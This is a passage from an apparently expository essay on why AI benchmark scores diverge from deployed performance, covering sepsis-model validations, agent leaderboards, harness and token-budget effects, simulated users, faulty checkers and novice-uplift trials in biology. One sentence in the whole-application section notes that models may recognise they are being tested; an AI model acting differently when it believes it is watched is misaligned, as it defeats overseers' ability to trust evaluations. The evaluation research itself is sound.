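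$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.625^2+200\times 2.5^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1562.5}=640$$

Even that is slightly optimistic here, because results vary more on the hard items, which have the largest weights, than on the routine ones. Treating the two types as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points around 77.5%, compared with ±1.8 points around the original 88%.

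The effective sample size shrinks quickly as test inputs differ more from deployment inputs. If only 10 of the 1,000 items had been hard, each would have needed a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would have been about 40.

All of this assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both settings. The error bound for importance-weighted classifiers in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) depends on the same condition. With coarse types like "routine" and "hard", the evaluator must also assume that hard inputs in deployment are about as hard as hard inputs in the test. The ImageNet rebuild gives reason for caution, because a small change in how the researchers chose photographs moved accuracy by about 14 points within the same categories.

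Reweighting can't make up for types of input that the test lacks entirely. Suppose 10% of real messages contain a photograph and none of the test items do. The weight for photographs would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. If the other 90% of messages have the half-and-half mix above, they contribute 0.9 × 77.5 = 69.75 points to the overall score. Messages with photographs add between 0 and 10 points, so the overall score lies between 69.75% and 79.75%. Adding more test items without photographs won't narrow that range. The evaluator needs some messages with photographs, and replaying real user traffic is one way to get them.

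### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

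In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

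Singh attributes the drop to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use, and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. So the two evaluations differed in what counted as a correct output, perhaps more than in the patient data the model received.

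Timing matters so much because the model's inputs include antibiotics. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score may rise, which looks like a successful prediction but gives the doctor no new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with other workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*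 report AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on the effect of setting in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (February 2026). They applied one definition of sepsis to 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at one system to 0.84 at another. The model and the definition were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the patients, the dates or the way each hospital works.

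The study's main subject was version 2, which Epic released in 2022. It did better than the original at every site, but its results also varied:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
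| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues think that version 2 is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of Emory's cases, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUROC does, because the hospital has to choose the score that triggers an alert. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

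All four systems had also tuned version 2 on their own past patients before switching it on, so these figures don't show how well an untuned copy would do at a new hospital. The figures also leave out some patients, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the encounters with sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the definition of sepsis alone can change the model's measured performance. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and checked the same scores against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules. That 0.09 difference is about half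 the largest gap between Epic's original claims and Michigan's finding, although it comes from a different version of the model.

### Does the better model stay better?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which will do better in deployment. Test scores can be a good guide to this even when they greatly overstate how well the models will do there.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image models on ordinary tests with their accuracy on shifted ones, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The relationship between the two accuracies was nearly linear after both were transformed with the inverse normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$. This held across architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and the fit was much tighter than theories like Ben-David and colleagues' suggest.

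Evaluators can use a line like that to forecast a new model's score under shift from its test score. Suppose that, on the line for earlier models, a test score of 90% corresponds to 80% under shift, and 95% corresponds to 88%. The slope is about 0.92 on the converted scale, so the forecast for a new model that scores 97% on the test is about 92% under shift. Evaluators still have to measure the earlier models under the shifted conditions, but they only need to run the ordinary test on the new one.

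Miller, Taori and colleagues report some exceptions to this pattern. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for detecting tumours in tissue from a new hospital.

D'Amour and colleagues had already described a reason for such exceptions in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but differ in ways that can't be seen in that data. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting models had nearly the same test accuracy, but their results varied more on stress tests. For example, models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a camera type absent from their training data. As with Goodman's green and grue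 emeralds, it may not be possible to distinguish such models using more data of the same kind.

These two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation depends on how much the models' accuracy varies. Suppose every model's accuracy under shift equals its test accuracy minus 10 points, give or take a random 2 points. If the models' test scores are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the correlation between test and shifted scores is about 0.99. If they all score between 89% and 90%, the correlation is about 0.14. A test can therefore separate weak models from strong ones under shift but be almost useless for choosing among the best few, which is the choice buyers usually face. The linear relationship is also less reliable when the shift removes a cue that only some models depend on.

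### Evidence from language-model agents

Language models seem to show both patterns. Xiao and Cheng found that 47 public models ranked almost the same on newly generated items as on the original ones. The results of a recent competition among agents (language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) were much less orderly.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 149 teams registered to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Teams could change how an agent plans its work on the planning track, and how it carries out a plan on the execution track. They developed their entries on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about types of equipment that the public ones didn't cover.

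| Track | Teams | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 |

The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On the planning track, scores fell by 11.3 points, but the teams partly kept their order. On the execution track, the average score hardly changed, but individual teams' scores changed a lot. One team that led the public ranking fell from 72.7 to 45.5, and two others rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

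Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to show that. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a June position paper with some of the same authors, interprets the same data more cautiously. It puts the 95% interval for the execution correlation at roughly −0.64 to +0.45 and calls that result "suggestive only". The interval excludes a strong positive correlation but not a moderate one. The paper describes the planning result as more robust.

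New equipment may not have caused all of the reshuffling. With 11 scenarios, one more success adds 9 points, and a score near 55% has a standard error of about 15 points if the scenarios are a random sample. Noise that large could reorder similar teams even if the equipment had stayed the same. The teams probably were similar, since they all had to use Llama 3 70B and could change only the instructions or code around it. The organisers also picked each team's best public result, which tends to favour lucky runs, so some of the planning track's 11-point drop would probably have happened on fresh scenarios about familiar equipment.

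*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites a study of general-purpose agents by Bandel and colleagues, in which the rank correlations between six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. An agent's rank on one benchmark therefore helps predict its rank on another, but how well depends on which two benchmarks are compared.

### Tests that shift conditions on purpose

Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a random split can leave the same artefact in the training and test data. Suppose one hospital sends in X-rays of its sickest patients and prints its name in the corner. A model can learn to predict illness from the name, and it will do well on the held-out X-rays because they have the name too. Testing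 it on X-rays from a hospital left out of training would reveal the problem, because those images would not carry a name it had learned.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose three criteria for checking whether a ranking of agents survives a shift, in order of severity:

- Held-out scenarios. The evaluator splits a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of topics in both parts, and compares the rankings. They regard failure here as damning and success as uninformative.
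- A held-out subset. The evaluator ranks agents on all but one of the benchmark's subsets, tests them on the one left out, and repeats this for each subset. A ranking from tasks about chillers, for example, may not hold for hydraulic pumps.
- Adversarial perturbation. The evaluator rewrites scenarios without changing what they ask, by paraphrasing them, renaming equipment ("Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06"), expressing dates differently or adding irrelevant details.

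They would consider their worry about leaderboards unfounded if the rank correlation reached 0.85 on at least two of the three. They haven't run the experiment yet.

A small slip in rewriting can change the correct answer. One of their own examples turns "last week" into "two weeks ago to one week ago". A user who says "last week" on a Friday may mean the previous Monday to Sunday or the past seven days, and the new wording matches neither exactly. An agent might therefore answer the two versions differently and be right both times.

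The size of the drop depends on what changes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes PHMForge, a benchmark of 99 industrial scenarios that includes tests of two such shifts. When the researchers rephrased requests in the vaguer style of a machine operator, the success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. Success was also lower on motors (42.7%) than on bearings (84.1%). The result for vaguer requests is easier to interpret, provided the requests still contain enough information to answer. The difference between motors and bearings may only mean that the motor tasks are harder, even for an agent with plenty of experience of motors.

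Testing a model on data from a later period than its training data shows whether it still performs well as conditions change. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy of the sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They calculated its AUROC for each week and detected no decline, although a test period of less than six months would miss slower changes.

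An evaluator can sometimes learn about a shift without new data by breaking down existing results by subgroup. Dutta and colleagues found that a sepsis model had an overall AUROC of 0.89 under the definition most common in research, but the AUROC was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those who were admitted. Patients who went home made up 68% of the encounters and hardly any of them had sepsis, so giving them low scores could be enough to raise the overall AUROC. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

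Results for subgroups with few cases can be misleading, however. Only one of the 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics had sepsis by that definition. The AUROC for this group was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.81. The interval looks precise because it came from resampling the same patients, which can't show how a second woman with sepsis would have scored. Under the CDC's definition there was also just one case, and the AUROC was 0.04.

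Tests on subgroups and perturbed inputs cover only the shifts that somebody thought to look for. All three criteria from Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues are also limited to a single benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data connecting the benchmark's rankings to what happens in a plant, such as how often operators overrule an agent or how many false alarms it prevents.

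## When the tested system is not the one released

In the invented example, accuracy on the real mix of questions fell from 78% to 74% when the company replaced the test's tools with the production ones, even though the model stayed the same. A score measures a model together with whatever the evaluator added to it, and teams tend to change most of those additions before release.

### What surrounds the model

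Besides the harness, the evaluator chooses sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A computing budget limits the work on each task, usually by capping time, turns or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Filters may block some requests and replies. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, also needs a host, and many companies offer hosting.

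Evaluators who compare models often use a simple setup. Epoch AI, for example, leaves the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) empty and uses each model's default temperature. Most products add more to the model, often including long instructions, access to company documents and their own filters, and their owners have a reason to limit what they spend on tokens. An owner may later translate the instructions, add a tool or move to a cheaper host without changing the model.

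Developers' self-reported figures can be hard to compare with each other because developers use different tools and average over different numbers of attempts. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, gives the example of the chart of SWE-bench Verified results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the post, the only comparable figures in that chart are those for two earlier Anthropic models.

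### How much the set-up matters

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports measurements for several of these parts. Prompts and temperature seem to matter least, at least for recent models on simple tests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. That six-point range is about 12 questions, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated a single set-up. The differences weren't statistically significant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* leaves out that caveat and presents the range as an effect of configuration, which the data don't establish.

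Harnesses matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. The benchmark's faulty problems probably don't explain this, since they were the same under every harness. Epoch AI recommends using one standard harness to compare models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out the best a model can do. A score from the standard harness may therefore describe a combination of model and harness that no customer uses.

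Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting providers, keeping everything else constant. Every model's score depended on the provider, and providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. The Decoder reads Epoch AI's chart as showing that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Scores varied because some providers refused requests due to rate limits, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the provider, so gpt-oss did equally well at all three levels.

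Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, whereas for its published benchmark scores it normally resolves all errors first. The 40-point spread therefore partly reflects service quality. But the stricter rule may better predict performance in use, because a customer who gets an empty reply has no answer either.

### Too little elicitation, and too much

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, for instance by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it work for longer. A test with little elicitation understates what users will achieve after months of experimenting, while a heavily tuned one overstates what people get by simply typing in a question.

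The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the first kind of error. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which argued that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI then ran frontier models on several benchmarks with a range of budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On around 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, agents succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more.

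The effect is larger when AISI expresses it as a time horizon. Here, that means how long a skilled human would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, the best current models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

A cap on tokens affects long tasks first. AISI finds that a task that would take a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0). No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Newer models make better use of additional tokens, so the cap also hides some of the progress between generations. For models released over the past year, the trend in the time horizon is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at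 2.5 million.

More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A plateau may also come from a limit on turns or time, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns can make a model appear to have reached its ceiling.

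The right token budget for a test depends on the claim the result is meant to support. Someone estimating what a well-funded attacker could do should use the 14-hour figure, or a higher one. A firm that uses a few thousand tokens per customer learns little from a test run that used 50 million.

Measurements of the opposite error, overtuning, are harder to find. The closest example is from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. According to Epoch AI, the AI developer MiniMax reports that its model scores 23 points higher through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most software supports. A buyer who reads the higher score and then connects through the standard interface should expect much worse performance. Epoch AI concludes instead that evaluators should use the developer's interface to avoid understating the model. Both readings are reasonable, because a score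 is misleading when customers connect through a different interface from the one tested. The example is an imperfect case of overtuning, since the gap comes from the interface and MiniMax itself supplied the number.

A single test can understate a model's abilities in one way and overstate them in another. When AISI ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the result understates what it could do with more tokens. But the networks lacked security features that real ones have, which made them easier targets.

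### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't show whether it would succeed again on a task it has just completed. For example, two hypothetical agents could both average 90%. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently on each run. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
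|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight runs of the same task | 43% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs of the same task | almost 100% | 90% |
| One success on each of eight different tasks | 43% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times. For agents in general, let $p_t$ be the chance of success on task $t$ and let there be $T$ tasks. Researchers write pass^k for the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does:

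$$\text{pass}^k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

Agents A and B are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 90% over independent runs has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

Agent B is more useful to a company, because the company can find out which tasks B fails and send those to its staff, whereas agent A could fail on any task. Agent A would be more dangerous if misused, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. As the last row of the table shows, B's consistency doesn't help a customer who brings eight different problems.

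Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistent real agents are. The team, at Princeton University, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, a test for general assistants, of which they used a 165-task part called the validation split. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which remained after earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Their measure of outcome consistency is

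$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. With enough runs, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1.

Consistency was modest for all 15 models. Answers varied even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, since rounding and server load can still change an answer. They also measured overall reliability by combining consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agents' confidence in their own work. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents mostly coped with deliberately introduced tool errors, but many did worse when the instructions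 were merely reworded.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. The consistency formula may also favor smaller models, because it gives full marks to a task that an agent fails every time. Using only five runs can also inflate scores, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2 by chance. The team used only one harness for each benchmark and notes that another might produce a different pattern.

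Anyone reporting an average can address this by running each task several times and publishing the results by task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group, asks NIST to recommend this. Much of the same information is in the variance within and between tasks, which Keller and colleagues use to put intervals on a score. All of agent A's variance is within tasks, while all of agent B's is between them. The comment also asks that reports state whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be useful to someone who reviews everything it does, but if it issued refunds on its own, it would get one in ten wrong.

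### When a model plays the customer

In many agent tests, the agent talks to a simulated user, usually played by a second language model. In τ-bench, this model plays an airline passenger or a shopper, using a script that describes what the customer wants. An automatic checker then compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The simulated customer is another part of the test set-up that is absent after release.

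In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of them.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users erred the other way, with success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following the script. In a small trial on 50 tasks, prompting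 a model to act more like a person made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

The participants were playing a role too, so the figure for paying customers may differ from 63.6%. The gap also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which tested GPT-4o as the agent, also found that results changed with the simulator. *UserProxyBench* (2026) therefore proposes scoring the simulated customer separately from the agent. That would catch a simulator that departs from its script, but a simulator that follows the script perfectly may still be much more patient than a person.

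### When the checker is wrong

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also judged whether the agent had solved their problem, and their verdicts often differed from the automatic checker's. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successes, and 33% of those that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. If 63.6% of these conversations passed, the verdicts differed on nearly half of them, even though the overall success rates would be within 5 points of each other. The participants' judgments aren't infallible, since a customer who receives a refund against company policy may well be satisfied. This version of τ-bench also has known errors. But an overall success rate can evidently be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

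A plain software fault can do more damage. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one that arose from the way a harness used τ-bench's checker. The checker records the agent's result, then resets the database and runs a reference solution to find out what the database should look like. Its verdict is correct, but it never restores the agent's version of the database. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which reads that verdict and stops. Chen's harness, however, scored each conversation separately after it had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the checker was comparing the reference solution with itself.

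Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. Over 4,320 conversations, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and these uneven losses changed their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third, behind two Qwen models whose scores are too close to rank.

Simple tests would have exposed the fault. An agent that changes nothing and says goodbye should fail a task that requires a change, but under the faulty scoring it passed the database check. Another test is to score the same conversation twice, which should give the same verdict. Chen built a set of such tests and tried them on checkers with deliberately introduced faults. The tests caught 54 of the 57 faulty checkers that behaved differently from a sound one. Chen designed both the faults and the tests, so the detection rate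 for unfamiliar faults could be lower. The method also didn't work on a second benchmark.

In the same experiments, changing the language had unpredictable effects. One agent sometimes stalled, sending a series of nearly empty replies. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, the share of stalled conversations rose from 6.5% to 13.2% on the shopping tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% on the airline tasks. Translating only the descriptions of the agent's tools into Chinese nearly eliminated stalling on the shopping tasks and raised success by almost 10 points. However, Chen ran the two versions at different times, and the provider could have altered the model in between. Even so, a company that launches its assistant in a second language should not assume that the original score still applies.

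### Testing the whole application

Because so many parts can change a result, an obvious response is to test the finished product. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, argues for this because people use applications, and the same weakness takes different forms in different ones. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong in general conversation, make up a refund policy as a customer-service chatbot, or pay out the wrong refund as an agent.

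Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do, with the production tools, filters and guardrails in place. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the test version should have a history too, because that history can affect its behaviour. Matching the production set-up may also make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. The evaluator must still simulate some of the connected tools to keep the test away from live services, so that a trial refund doesn't move real money. The simulated tools should return the same kinds of output as the originals, including occasional errors.

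An overall result doesn't show which part failed. If a customer's address leaks, the agent may have fetched a record it had no right to see, or it may have needed the address for its work and the output filter missed it. Singapore AISI recommends finding the cause by testing the components separately and reading the logs.

Whole-application tests don't replace tests of the model. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary user will meet, but turning them off shows what the model could do if someone got around them. A developer also can't test every product that other companies will build on its model, and each company's result applies to its own combination of parts. Singapore AISI lists comparing these results across deployments as an unsolved problem.

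## From a correct answer to a useful result

A correct answer helps only if the user asked about the right problem and can act on the reply. Most benchmarks test neither condition, because they supply complete questions and score only the model's output. In the invented example, the assistant answers 74% of test questions correctly but solves 60% of problems for live customers, where both conditions also matter.

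Fairly small losses could produce that gap. Suppose 90% of customers mention everything the assistant needs, and it answers 74% of them correctly. It answers only half of the other 10% correctly because they leave something out. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 74% + 0.1 × 50% = 71.6%. If customers carry out 84% of the correct answers properly, and wrong answers solve nothing, the assistant solves 0.84 × 71.6% ≈ 60% of problems. A developer who sees only the 60% can't tell whether the assistant should ask better questions, give better answers or explain its answers more clearly.

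An answer can also be scored as correct without being what the user needed. The best evidence of this comes from software, where a project's maintainers can judge code that has passed automated tests.

### Medical advice for the public

Models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined that use in a randomised, preregistered study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, in which members of the public asked language models for medical advice. According to heise online, collaboration with the models fails when real people ask the questions.

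The researchers read 30 of the cases and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Thirty cases are enough to show what kinds of mistakes people and models make together, but too few to show how common each kind is.

An exam question rules out the first kind of mistake because its author has already decided which symptoms matter and written them down. But someone with a severe headache may not know that a stiff neck is important, and may not mention it unless asked. An evaluator could test for this by leaving a symptom out of the question and checking whether the model asks about it.

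That would be a better test, but a person or a program still has to play the patient. Bean and colleagues conclude that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predict the problems that appear when people use the models, and that the models are not ready for direct patient care. Their conclusion about simulations fits what Zhou and colleagues found in customer service, where simulated customers tended to give all their details at once.

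### Novices in a laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help beginners acquire dangerous biological skills. Models do well on biology benchmarks, but those are written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial of how much the models help beginners.

The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 used the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 used the internet without language models. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

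The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five with the internet only (6.6%). Far fewer people succeeded than anyone had expected:

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
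| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The 95% interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against models raising the number of novices who complete the sequence by a factor of more than about 2.6, or cutting it to less than a quarter. But the interval includes both no effect and the doubling that the planners and forecasters roughly expected.

The result is more informative in percentage points. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a difference between about 10 points lower with models and 7 points higher. That range excludes the rises of 22 and 15 points in the first two rows of the table, but it doesn't exclude a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. The trial is useful for estimating how many more novices would succeed under these conditions, but much less so for estimating how far models multiply a beginner's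 chances.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates they observed. If models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pools all five tasks in the trial. It treats the tasks as a sample from a larger collection of similar ones, much as Keller and colleagues treat benchmark items. For a typical task, access to language models multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Five tasks provide limited evidence about others, but the group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. Those 21 leads are not independent evidence, since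 the same people took each step and had to finish the early ones to reach the later ones.

Cell culture, the task with the clearest difference, had a success rate of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. One significant result is weak evidence on its own, because the study tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways.

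Novices seem to gain more from AI models on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. That ratio, about 3.4, is above the upper limit for the laboratory sequence. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hands-on work, but it shows that a large gain on written tests can coexist with little or no gain in the laboratory.

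Experts write the benchmark questions, which may partly explain why a correct answer doesn't always lead to a useful result. They use the right technical terms and would notice if a reply was wrong, while a novice may do neither. In the laboratory trial, participants who used models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

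Hong and colleagues say part of the gap may come from how poorly their participants used the models rather than from the benchmarks, in which case more skilled novices would do better. They also warn against using the result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could make possible.

### Eye screening in Thailand

A system can also read every input well and still fit badly into the work around it. Nurses screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, by photographing the retina. Earlier work had shown that algorithms could detect the disease about as accurately as specialists, and *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested one on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme.

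In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied a deep-learning system in use. In partnership with Thailand's health ministry, they observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in two provinces. They found several social and environmental factors that affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the aim of such research as learning how algorithms help with diagnosis or inadvertently hinder it.

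All the photographs in the 2019 validation were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, but a clinic can't leave out patients whose photographs are not. Suppose a system reads 95% of clear photographs correctly, but 20% of the photographs that nurses take are unusable. Only 76% of patients then get a correct reading from their first photograph. A nurse has to photograph the patients with unusable photographs again or refer them to a specialist, which takes time and may require a journey that some patients won't make.

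### Code that passes its tests

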